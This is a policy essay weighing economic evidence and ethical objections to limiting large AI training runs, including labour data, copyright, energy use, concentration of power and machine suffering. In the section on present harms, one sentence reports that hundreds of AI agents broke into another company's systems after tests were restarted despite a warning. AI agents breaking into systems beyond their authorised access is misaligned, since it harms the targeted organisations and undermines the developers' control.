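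*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that the profits still have to go to someone. If wages disappear, all income goes to the owners of capital, who by default are people. Even if AI systems earned their own money, governments could tax it. Power would therefore become concentrated in a small group of humans rather than being lost by all of them. The heads of a few governments and AI companies could also ask honest AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and they are few enough to strike a deal. The essay's rough guess is that humans all losing power despite well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

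A LessWrong post, *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, counters that owning today's capital may be worth little. During the industrial revolution, factory owners started with far less wealth than landowners but soon overtook them, because factories earned much more than land and were easier to expand. New kinds of capital could leave today's shareholders behind in the same way. The example is good evidence that wealth can move to a new group of humans, but much weaker evidence that humans as a whole can lose it, since the factory owners were also people.

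The objection about ownership is a reason to think extinction by this route is less likely, but it should do little to reassure anyone without substantial capital. An oligarchy would still take away most people's influence over their own lives, perhaps permanently.

Jedlička (2026) raises a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, that such scenarios show societies sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. He points out that they include feedback that worsens the decline but none that slows it, although people have often organised against technologies that threatened them. Sanders's bill to halt data-centre construction until Congress protects workers is an early example of the resistance he has in mind. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but expect corporate lobbying, persuasive AI and automated surveillance to weaken it. Jedlička is more convincing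 about the early stages, when strikes and elections still hurt the people in charge. He also warns that the conflict could be highly disruptive, even before the most advanced systems arrive.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that a slow process gives people time to understand it and respond, so it may be better to wait until the problem is clearer. But people's bargaining power erodes in the meantime, so the best time to write protections into law is while governments still need people's work and taxes.

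That time is unlikely to run out by 2030. Even in the extreme scenario, workers receive 45 per cent of national income, and pay outside knowledge work is a third higher than it would have been without AI. Governments could do without people only once machines could also do the physical work, including that of soldiers and police.

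## Checking the economic argument against labour data

US unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). That is close to the rate Korinek and colleagues' model gives for 2030 without AI, so there is no sign yet of their extreme scenario in the national figure. But hiring had stalled, and a national rate can stay low while one group of workers loses out. Economists therefore look for AI's effects by comparing jobs more exposed to it with jobs less exposed.

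### How economists measure exposure

Most measures of occupations' exposure to AI start from O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in about 800 occupations. In 2023 Tyna Eloundou and colleagues gave each task a score, β. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least double the speed of the work, 0.5 if that would also take software built on the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure is the average score of its tasks.

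β describes what is possible, not what people do. Anthropic therefore built a second measure, observed exposure, which counts a task only if people use Claude for it often enough at work. The task gets full weight if Claude does it automatically and half weight if Claude assists a person. Suppose a job has four tasks that each take a quarter of the week, with β scores of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0. Its average β is 0.625. If people automate the first task with Claude, use Claude as an assistant on the second and do the rest themselves, its observed exposure is only 0.375.

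Language models could in theory speed up 94 per cent of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, but Anthropic found enough use of Claude to cover only 33 per cent. Approving drug refills, for example, has the highest score for theoretical exposure (a β of 1), yet Anthropic has never seen Claude do it. About 30 per cent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, have no observed exposure in Anthropic's data.

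Neither measure shows whether an employer needs fewer people. Workers exposed to AI also differed from other workers before ChatGPT existed. Those in the most exposed quarter earned 47 per cent more than those with no exposure and were almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree, so anything else that hurt well-paid office workers after 2022 would look like an effect of AI.

### Young workers in American payrolls

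*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. It follows a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by β and compares how employment in each group changed after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). By the same measure, the shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025. The 19 per cent is a relative shortfall, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs, as total employment in the age group fell by only about 2 per cent.

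Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and employment across the whole sample grew by about 6 per cent. Firms hired fewer young workers in exposed occupations but didn't shed them any faster than before. Base pay hardly diverged, though the records leave out bonuses and shares. Employment losses were greatest in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where people use it mainly as an assistant.

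Several other things happened at about the same time. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, which discourages firms from expanding. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Remote work may have made it harder to train juniors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found much the same pattern when they excluded technology firms or computer occupations, so over-hiring in that industry can't be the whole story. For the other explanations, they compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth:

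| Adjusting for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

Interest rates seem to explain almost none of the link between AI exposure and employment, partly because the jobs most sensitive to them, such as construction, are little exposed to AI. However, the measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rate rises affected office work. The evidence on remote work is also contested. The economists Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work accounts for much of the link.

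Adjusting for education makes the most difference, halving the gap, and with all three adjustments the remainder is small enough to be chance. This is hard to interpret because language models are best at the kind of written knowledge that universities teach. Adjusting for education may remove the effects of other shocks to graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, but it may also remove part of AI's effect.

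The history of the gap gives some support to an AI explanation. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, gaining 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only undid the boom. A return to normal would have ended there, in late 2022, but the fall continued for more than three years.

A bigger problem is that the gap nearly disappears in a national survey. Between 2022 and 2024, employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind growth in the least exposed fifth by 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, where the true figure could be zero. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. In their summary of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the patterns descriptive and say the data alone cannot establish how much AI caused. Although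 the 19 per cent figure is good evidence of a change at these firms, it is a poor estimate of AI's effect on young Americans in general.

### Other designs and other countries

A firm in trouble may stop hiring junior office staff for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Researchers can rule this out by comparing occupations within the same employer. AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* describes a Swedish study that did so using official records of the entire workforce up to June 2025. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell by 6.5 per cent relative to less exposed ones. The comparison controls for shocks that affect a whole firm, but not for those that affect one occupation across all firms, such as a change in how companies train programmers. The researchers attribute the overall decline in job advertisements mainly to a weak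 economy.

Another approach compares firms that adopt AI with firms that don't. As AI World explains, Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum (2025) tracked 285,000 firms and counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for people to integrate AI into its business. From early 2023, junior hiring slowed sharply at the adopters while senior employment kept growing. This design captures a firm's actual decision to use AI, but a firm that already plans to employ fewer juniors has more reason to adopt it. The slowdown also began suspiciously early, since the models of early 2023 could do little of a junior employee's job unaided.

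*Generative AI*, a study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hires of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall at 75,000 hires a year among people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts were ending too, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms. When fewer people leave, a firm can keep the same number of staff while hiring less, so a fall in hiring doesn't show that the work has disappeared. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) points out that jobs people can do from home are also easier to automate, so the effects of AI are as hard to separate from those of remote work in France as in America.

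Canadian data give the least support to the claim that AI is already eliminating jobs. Mehdi and Frenette, in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of how exposed an occupation was to AI. A later Statistics Canada study, reported in MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, also found little evidence that AI caused the fall in youth hiring. CSLS's *The Weakest Link* dates the slump in Canada's youth labour market to early 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared, but the slump was worst among teenagers, whose unemployment rate passed 20 per cent by mid-2026. Teenagers mostly work in shops and restaurants, where a language model can replace very little of the work, so something else must have caused much of the slump. In other countries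 too, the timing of a slump is therefore weak evidence that AI caused it.

The Canadian data aren't entirely reassuring. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people from highly exposed occupations were having increasing trouble finding work. Employment in an occupation can grow even as people who lose their jobs in it take longer to find work.

### Unemployment surveys and companies' own explanations

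Anthropic's researchers looked at unemployment because unemployed people want a job and haven't found one, whereas a fall in hiring may only mean that people have gone elsewhere. They used the monthly survey behind the official US unemployment rate to compare the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30 per cent who have no observed exposure. The difference in unemployment between the two groups had barely changed since ChatGPT's release. Their method could detect a change of about one percentage point, so it would have detected a white-collar recession that doubled exposed workers' unemployment from 3 to 6 per cent.

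Comparing unemployment among more and less exposed workers would not pick up a rise that affected all workers equally. It could also miss graduates who have never had a job, because the survey has no previous occupation to record for them. Anthropic also looked at hiring, and found that 22- to 25-year-olds were 14 per cent less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation than in 2022. The result was only just statistically significant, but it comes from a national survey and agrees in direction with the payroll data.

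Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, updated this work in July 2026. As Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained...*, McCrory found no material rise in US unemployment due to AI and did not expect a noticeable one within a year, though he acknowledged that hiring of young people in exposed jobs had softened. In May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. That period runs until May 2030, so the present rate doesn't refute him, but unemployment has not yet begun to rise as he predicted.

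From May 2023 to October 2026, companies explicitly attributed 208,000 layoffs in the United States to AI, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers have typically laid off or dismissed more than 1.5 million people a month in recent years. The count is also unreliable. A company that hired too many people or is losing customers may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient. Another may keep quiet about AI to avoid bad publicity, and the count leaves out companies that stop hiring instead of laying people off.

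Goldman also estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. Subtracting the dismissals from this figure would not show that AI has created 111,000 jobs, because the dismissals are a total over three and a half years, including people who soon found other work, while the construction figure measures how many extra people are employed at one time. New jobs for electricians also don't help graphic designers who were dismissed. The construction figure is relevant to the economic harm a limit could cause, since a halt to new data centres like the one Sanders proposed would put many of those jobs at risk.

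### Whether to wait for clearer data

People who want to act early argue that models improve faster than anyone can measure their effects. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues published in August 2026, the latest American Community Survey they could use covered 2024. If the length of task that models can manage doubles every four months, it grows about thirtyfold in the 20 months between the end of 2024 and publication. Payroll data arrive within weeks, but faster data don't make it easier to separate AI's effects from other causes. DG Trésor, the French finance ministry's economics department, concluded in June that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms' adoption remains modest. By the time studies can determine it, a generation of graduates may have missed the junior jobs in which they would have learned their professions.

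Sceptics reply that economists have overestimated threats to jobs before. Anthropic's researchers cite a well-known estimate that about a quarter of US jobs were vulnerable to being moved abroad. A decade later, most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth. Like β, the estimate measured what companies could do, and they often didn't do it. McCrory adds that there is no occupation in O*NET in which Claude handles every task, so people still have to direct it and catch its mistakes.

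The offshoring example is a good reason not to read exposure as a forecast of job losses, but a weaker reason to expect AI to turn out the same way, because models can do more and more tasks. Amodei has suggested that when AI does 90 per cent of a job, people will do the other 10 per cent and become ten times as productive. That keeps everyone employed only if customers buy ten times as much and later models don't take over the remaining 10 per cent. McCrory accepts that his conclusions might not hold if AI began to automate innovation.

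The argument about timing also tends to treat AI capability and employment as if they moved together, but capability affects employment through employers' use of AI, which is changing more slowly. Genre and Parpais report that in a survey of some 7,000 French firms in early 2026, two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees already used generative AI, mainly in support functions. The firms expected it to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. Employers' plans may therefore give governments some warning before the losses appear in the statistics.

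The case that serious harm has begun would be stronger if the gap spread to workers in their thirties, or if firms started dismissing exposed staff as well as hiring fewer. It would also be stronger if exposed workers' unemployment rose by a percentage point or more relative to everyone else's, or if the gap appeared clearly in national surveys and survived an adjustment for education. The sceptics would be right if hiring in exposed jobs recovered along with the economy while use of AI kept rising, or if today's 22-year-olds had caught up by age 28. So far the trouble is mostly confined to young people's hiring, which fits either the early stage of a serious disruption or an ordinary slowdown that falls hardest on newcomers.

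None of these studies shows whether newer models are causing the harm, and the economic case for a training limit depends on that. β reflects what language models could do in early 2023, so the 19 per cent shortfall is in jobs that those models could already speed up. The shortfall has widened since, which could be because newer models are better or because more firms have started using AI. Researchers could find out by separating tasks that models could do in 2023 from tasks that only later models can do. If hiring fell mainly for the newer tasks, soon after the models that can do them came out, that would suggest that larger training runs were causing the harm and that a limit could prevent more of it. If hiring fell mainly for the older tasks, a limit would do little for young workers, because employers already have the models that are replacing them.

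## Assessing the ethical objections to large-scale training

Some objections to large-scale training would still apply even if every displaced worker found a better job. They concern what developers have a right to do to other people, and perhaps to the AI systems themselves. These objections support limiting the size of training runs only if the wrong grows with size. If the wrong lies in how a company gets its data or electricity, the company could commit it in a small run or avoid it in a large one.

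### Risk of death without consent

AI developers have not asked anyone's permission to take the risks of large-scale training, although Amodei himself has put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. Expecting a good outcome does not remove the need for consent, just as a surgeon who expects an operation to save a patient's life still needs the patient's permission. The 2023 pause letter, reproduced in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), contains a related objection: "Such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders."

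Requiring everyone's consent to a risk would forbid almost everything, including driving, which endangers pedestrians who never agreed to it. In 2003 the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Driving meets this standard because pedestrians benefit from ambulances and deliveries, and drivers have to pass a test and carry insurance. Frontier training does poorly by it. A company head and a farmer in Malawi would die in the same catastrophe, but the company head stands to gain far more from success, and nobody could compensate the dead. Cheap cures for common diseases might still leave the farmer better off on balance, but the developers would have to show that they would.

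Stopping AI also puts people at risk without their consent, because some would die waiting for a cure. Many philosophers think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. That is a good reply to a company that wants to develop AI despite the risks, but it supports a government ban less well, because the government would be actively stopping someone else from developing the cure.

If consent has to come from the public as a whole, polls might show whether the public has refused. In September 2026 Quinnipiac University asked Americans: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) reports that 38 per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned, and infers that most Americans believe the risk exists. But the question was about what "could potentially"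 happen, and a person can be somewhat concerned about a very small chance. In a Pew survey that Roser also cites, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI and 9 per cent more excited than concerned, but 37 per cent chose the middle answer.

Asking people about the pace of AI development comes closer to asking for their permission. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 per cent of 2,140 American adults held that view in late September, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. Only 8 per cent thought AI was developing too slowly. Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), for the Associated Press, reports that about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. However, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*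 found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies, and respondents worried much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans.

People don't consent to the risk from a chatbot's successor by using the chatbot, because they would face the same risk if they gave it up. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, also describes a Gallup finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tend to be more fearful about the future.

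Americans also can't refuse on behalf of everyone else. In 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults felt positive about AI than negative (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). But those feelings aren't permission to risk anyone's life. The American polls give democratic support to pacing and outside supervision but very little to an indefinite ban. The consent objection applies to the size of training runs only if larger runs are more dangerous, and a developer could largely answer it by showing that its next model was safe.

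### The quarrel over present harms

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell were among the writers of "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models that the pause letter cited. Within days of the letter, they published a response that shared its distrust of tech leaders but rejected most of its other arguments. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023) objects that talk of "powerful digital minds" draws attention away from harms that companies are already causing: the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft", the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. It also argues that such talk lets companies avoid responsibility, which it places on the builders and not on the machine.

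Gebru and colleagues want companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to answer for what their products do. They agree that unelected tech leaders should not make the decisions about AI, but they don't want academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money to make them either. They want the people most affected to have a say, such as migrants at automated borders, artists and gig workers. Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring present harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

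Their claim that the letter addresses none of the present harms goes too far, because the letter includes questions about propaganda and lost jobs. The claim about distraction is partly testable. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading headlines about AI destroying humanity made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence about newspaper readers, but it doesn't show whether legislators and research funders, who have limited time and money, neglect one problem for the other.

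The two camps have since moved closer on what governments should do and, to a lesser extent, on what to fear. Sanders now cites jobs, privacy and human extinction in a single speech. Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face argued in 2025 that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, because people face greater risks as they give up more control. A year later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The attack makes it hard to keep calling dangerous autonomy imaginary, but it also supports the point about responsibility, because OpenAI had restarted the tests after a warning. Others have not changed their positions. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat predictions of doom and of utopia as two forms of the same hype. Both camps want outside scrutiny, but Amodei's proposals concern dangerous capabilities, whereas Gebru and colleagues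 also wanted to know whose work went into the model.

### Other people's words and badly paid labour

A training dataset of 10 trillion word fragments includes books, articles, code and conversations by millions of people, few of whom gave permission. Many of them object that a company is using their work, without paying them, to build a product that competes with them.

Developers answer that a model learns from a book much as a student does, and that copyright protects an author's sentences but not facts or style. American judges have accepted part of this. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought, but not build a library of pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. In the same week as Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case but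 warned that training without permission would often be unlawful, because a model can flood the market with competing works. No student can do that, which weakens the developers' comparison, and even a ruling that training is legal would not show that it is fair.

Training a model on pirated novels is the same kind of wrong whatever the model's size, and licensing the text avoids it. But a duty to pay for text would add the most to the cost of the largest runs. If a book has about 130,000 word fragments, 10 trillion fragments are equivalent to 77 million books, which would cost about $230 billion at the settlement's rate of $3,000 a book. That figure is far too high for a realistic licence, since the settlement was for piracy and most web text would sell for much less, but even a hundredth of it would be a serious expense. A rule requiring permission could therefore slow scaling even if it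 set no limit on compute.

Training also depends on people who write, rate and filter text. In January 2023 *Time* magazine reported that workers in Kenya took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence, so that OpenAI could build a filter for ChatGPT. Several workers described lasting psychological harm. Under its contract with their employer, Sama, OpenAI paid $12.50 an hour for the work.

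These jobs may have paid better than the alternatives, but that doesn't excuse low pay when the client was paying at least six times as much. Defenders can also object that a training limit would take the income away, and they are right that a limit is the wrong remedy. Better wages, counselling and the right to refuse disturbing material would help these workers, while a compute cap would leave their conditions unchanged. Developers also now pay doctors, lawyers and programmers far more to produce training data, so scaling doesn't inherently depend on poverty wages.

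### Electricity, water and local bills

The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that the world's data centres had used about 415 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity use. It expected them to use more than twice as much by 2030. The share is higher in the United States, where Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory put it at 4.4 per cent for 2023 and forecast 6.7 to 12 per cent by 2028.

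Other electricity customers bear some of the cost of data centres. PJM, which runs the electricity grid for 13 American states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions to make sure that enough power stations will be available. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day to $270 for the year that began in June 2025. The grid's independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost to data centres, which is about $140 for each person PJM serves, though businesses pay part of it. Higher demand doesn't always raise bills, because it can spread the fixed costs of a grid over more customers. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley and the consultancy Brattle found that, between 2019 and 2024, states where demand grew faster tended to have smaller price rises. But bills go up when demand grows faster than supply, as it did in PJM's area.

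Data centres' water use is a local problem rather than a national one. American data centres directly consumed about 66 billion litres in 2023, less than the country's public water systems supply in half a day. But in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021.

Training runs account for only a small part of data centres' electricity use. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling, a run of 10²⁶ operations (the threshold in California's law) takes about 70 million chip-hours and 97 million kilowatt-hours. That would supply about 9,000 American homes for a year, but it is only 0.02 per cent of what the world's data centres used in 2024. A run a hundred times as large would use about 2 per cent on the same chips. The rest goes on experiments, answering users'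 questions and computing unrelated to AI.

A training limit might therefore save very little power. In the pause that the AI Futures Project describes, companies use all their chips to serve customers, so the chips would keep drawing power. Sanders's proposed halt to new data centres would address this objection much better than a compute cap, as would a rule that makes data centres pay for the power stations and lines they need.

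### Wealth and power in a few companies

Concentration of power is more closely tied to size. At $2 per chip-hour, the final computation alone for the example run costs about $140 million. A run a hundred times as large would cost about $14 billion, which only a handful of companies and governments could afford. Each increase in scale reduces the number of people who decide what the leading models will do, which questions they will refuse and who may use them.

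Part of the worry is that workers' share of income may fall as machines take over tasks. But power over others can be objectionable even if everyone is well off. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree when someone can interfere in their lives at will, however kindly that person behaves. A business is in a similar position if it depends on a model whose maker can cut off its access. Only 27 per cent of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, according to a Bentley University and Gallup poll reported by Semafor.

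A low compute cap would weaken the companies' advantage. On the same assumptions, the largest run allowed under the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations would cost about $1.4 million, which many universities could afford. A pause at today's level would weaken it less, because smaller developers could catch up in capability but the leading companies would keep their customers, their chips and the best existing models.

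Someone has to enforce the limit, and a regulator that can forbid computation is powerful too. If it grants exemptions, the largest companies have the most lawyers to apply for them. In Labow's poll, 39 per cent of respondents trusted neither main party to handle AI well. This objection supports limiting the scale of training only if the limit applies to the leading companies and the government that enforces it answers to courts and voters. Breaking up companies or giving the public a share in them would address ownership more directly.

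### The value of work

A generous income for everyone would answer many economic complaints about automation, but not the complaint that people would lose the work itself. Catholic teaching has made this argument for more than a century. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is about safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. Leo XIV signed it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII defended industrial workers' right to a living wage and to form associations.

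In 1981 John Paul II added to this tradition a distinction between work in the objective sense, which is what a person produces, and work in the subjective sense, which is what the person does and becomes in producing it. He held that the subjective sense gives work its dignity. A machine can take over making a carpenter's products, but it can't develop the carpenter's skill on the carpenter's behalf. The philosophers Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog make a secular version of the case, listing four goods besides money that people get from work: excellence, contributing to society, community and recognition.

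The classic evidence comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed around 1930. Marie Jahoda and her colleagues found that the unemployed villagers had far more free time but did less with it. Loans from the village library fell by about half, even though it had stopped charging. But the villagers had also become very poor, so the study can't show what would happen to people who lost their work but kept their income.

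But many jobs are dull, dangerous or humiliating, and many retired people find skill and company elsewhere. The philosopher John Danaher argues that people should therefore welcome automation. He is persuasive about bad jobs, but recognition is harder to replace than skill or company, because it depends partly on other people needing what one does, and they rarely need what one does as a hobby.

The loss of fulfilling work happens when employers use AI models, so it concerns training only indirectly. More capable models can take over more of that work, and a slower pace would give people time to find other ways to be useful. Pope Francis made a similar but more general plea in *Laudato si'* (2015), writing that "we do need to slow down" while denying that anyone wanted to go back to the Stone Age. This argument supports slowing training, but a permanent ban would need the much stronger claim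 that people cannot live well without paid work, which the lives of many retired people contradict.

### Whether training could create suffering

The remaining objection is that the machines themselves might suffer. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger calls for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. He defines negative phenomenology as any conscious experience that a system would avoid if it had the choice. He fears an "explosion" of it because software can be copied, so a few million people could end up responsible for a far larger number of suffering minds.

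He argues that nobody should risk increasing the suffering in the universe without very good reasons, especially when the increase could be vast and irreversible. Because there is no accepted theory of consciousness or suffering, he says, nobody can calculate this risk. He concludes that people should hold off while they learn more, and lift or extend the ban according to what they find. He also proposes conditions that any suffering system must meet. For example, it must be conscious and have a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences the pain as its own. If engineers reliably blocked any one of these conditions, they would prevent the suffering.

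Metzinger assumes that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. Someone who weighs the two equally would have to count the good lives that a ban prevents. His refusal to run incalculable risks is also open to Sunstein's objection to the strong precautionary principle. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) goes further and calls the argument unsound because it rests on a category error. That charge would succeed if it made no sense to speak of a machine suffering, but philosophers disagree about whether it does, and Metzinger's argument requires only that machine suffering be possible.

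In 2024 the philosophers Robert Long and Jeff Sebo and their colleagues argued that there was a realistic possibility that some AI systems would be conscious in the near future, and that developers should start assessing their models for signs of consciousness. Anthropic began a research programme on model welfare in 2025 and let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, replied that there was no evidence of consciousness in today's models and that studying their welfare was premature and dangerous. He said it would encourage people to believe, wrongly, that AI is conscious and to campaign for AI rights.

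Asking models whether they feel pain doesn't help much. They learn from text in which people constantly describe their feelings, so they could talk convincingly about pain without having any, and developers can train them to deny it. Suleyman is right that people will be fooled into thinking models have feelings, but that is a reason to research carefully how to tell whether a model has them. He offers no test that would show the models feel nothing.

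Metzinger's argument gives little support to a limit based on size. He points out that intelligence and consciousness need not go together, so a fairly simple system might suffer intensely, and a compute cap would still allow it. The number of copies people run could also matter more than the compute used to train the model. His ban depends instead on what researchers know they are risking. On a strict reading, it would cover any company that considers it a serious possibility that its models are conscious and trains the next one anyway, whatever the size of the run. A company that never looked into the question might escape the ban, which would perversely reward ignorance.

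## Comparing a training limit with other remedies for economic harm

A training limit can protect only the work that today's models can't do, because employers can keep adopting the models already on sale. Even for that work, alternatives include measures that act on employers directly or help people after they lose their jobs.

### Time to adjust

The best economic case for a limit is that it could slow automation. Each new generation of models can do some tasks that the last one couldn't. If a limit delays the next generation, the people who do those tasks have longer to find other work.

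Suppose AI displaces 4 per cent of workers a year for four years, and the economy can re-employ 2.5 per cent a year. After four years, 16 per cent have lost their jobs and 10 per cent have found new ones, which leaves 6 per cent out of work. If the same 16 per cent lose their jobs over eight years, 2 per cent do so each year, and the economy can re-employ them all.

Once the layoffs stopped, the economy would need another 2.4 years to re-employ the 6 per cent who were out of work. Over the whole period, the faster schedule would leave displaced workers without a job for an average of 1.2 years, on top of the time an ordinary job search takes.

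A training limit could not slow all of these losses. Suppose existing models still cause half of them over four years, and the limit spreads the other half over eight. Then 3 per cent of workers lose their jobs in each of the first four years, and the share left over peaks at 2 per cent instead of 6. So a limit could do a lot of good even if it slowed only half of the losses.

The example assumes a re-employment rate, which would fall if better AI also took the jobs that displaced people would have moved into. With no re-employment, 16 per cent would end up out of work on either schedule, though on the slower one they would keep their wages for two more years on average. Slower change also lets employers cut some jobs through retirement. If careers last 40 years, about 2.5 per cent of workers retire each year, so employers can shrink an occupation at that rate without dismissing anyone. But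 they would have to stop hiring, which would shut young people out of the occupation, and American payroll data suggest that this may already be happening to some of them.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei accepts the argument from time. He thinks policy can help most by "buying us time", by slowing job losses and supporting the people affected. But he proposes subsidies for keeping and retraining staff, not limits on AI training. The economists Nils Lehr and Pascual Restrepo likewise found in 2023 that when workers adjust slowly, a temporary tax on the technology that displaces them can make society better off. The argument from time supports slowing displacement, and a training limit is a rather indirect way to do that.

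| Measure | What it changes | Main cost | Whom it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training limit | When new tasks become automatable | Delays every benefit of better models | People whose work existing models can do |
| Automation tax | Whether replacing a person is profitable | Some useful automation, and the work of measuring it | People already displaced, unless they receive the revenue |
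| Income support and retraining | What happens after a job loss | Public money | New entrants, if help depends on a past job |
| Rules on how firms use AI | How fast firms replace staff | Keeps some unproductive jobs going | People whom firms never hire |
| Data-centre moratorium | Computing power for both training and use | Construction jobs and dearer AI | People whom existing data centres can replace |

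### An automation tax

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas tested six remedies for their layoff trap, in which each firm ignores the sales that its layoffs cost its rivals. Only an automation tax, a charge on each task moved from a person to a machine, removed the problem completely. The right rate is the part of the damage that the firm doesn't already bear:

τ = ℓ(1 − 1/N)

where ℓ is the spending the industry loses per automated task and N is the number of firms. In the earlier example, with five firms, a wage of $100 a task and $35 of lost spending, the tax is $28. Each firm then automates 35 per cent of its tasks instead of 63, which is what the firms would choose if they decided together.

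The other five remedies do less because they don't make a firm pay for the sales its rivals lose:

- **Basic income.** An unconditional payment raises a firm's sales by the same amount whether or not it automates, so the firm automates just as much.
- **A tax on profits.** The government takes the same share of whatever the firm earns, so the most profitable amount of automation doesn't change.
- **Retraining.** This helps by raising the income that displaced workers recover. If they recovered 60 per cent of their lost pay instead of 30, the firms would automate 66 per cent of tasks when 50 would be best for them jointly. The gap would narrow from 28 points to 16.
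- **Shares for workers.** Even if the five firms gave their workers all the profits, they would still automate 58 per cent.
- **Agreements between firms.** Each firm does better by breaking the agreement.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas judge each measure only by whether it corrects the loss of demand. A basic income that fails their test could still keep people out of poverty, and a profit tax could pay for it. A tax meant to correct the loss of demand should be small if the loss is small. In the example, the right tax drops from $28 to $2.80 when workers spend 5 per cent of their income in the industry instead of half.

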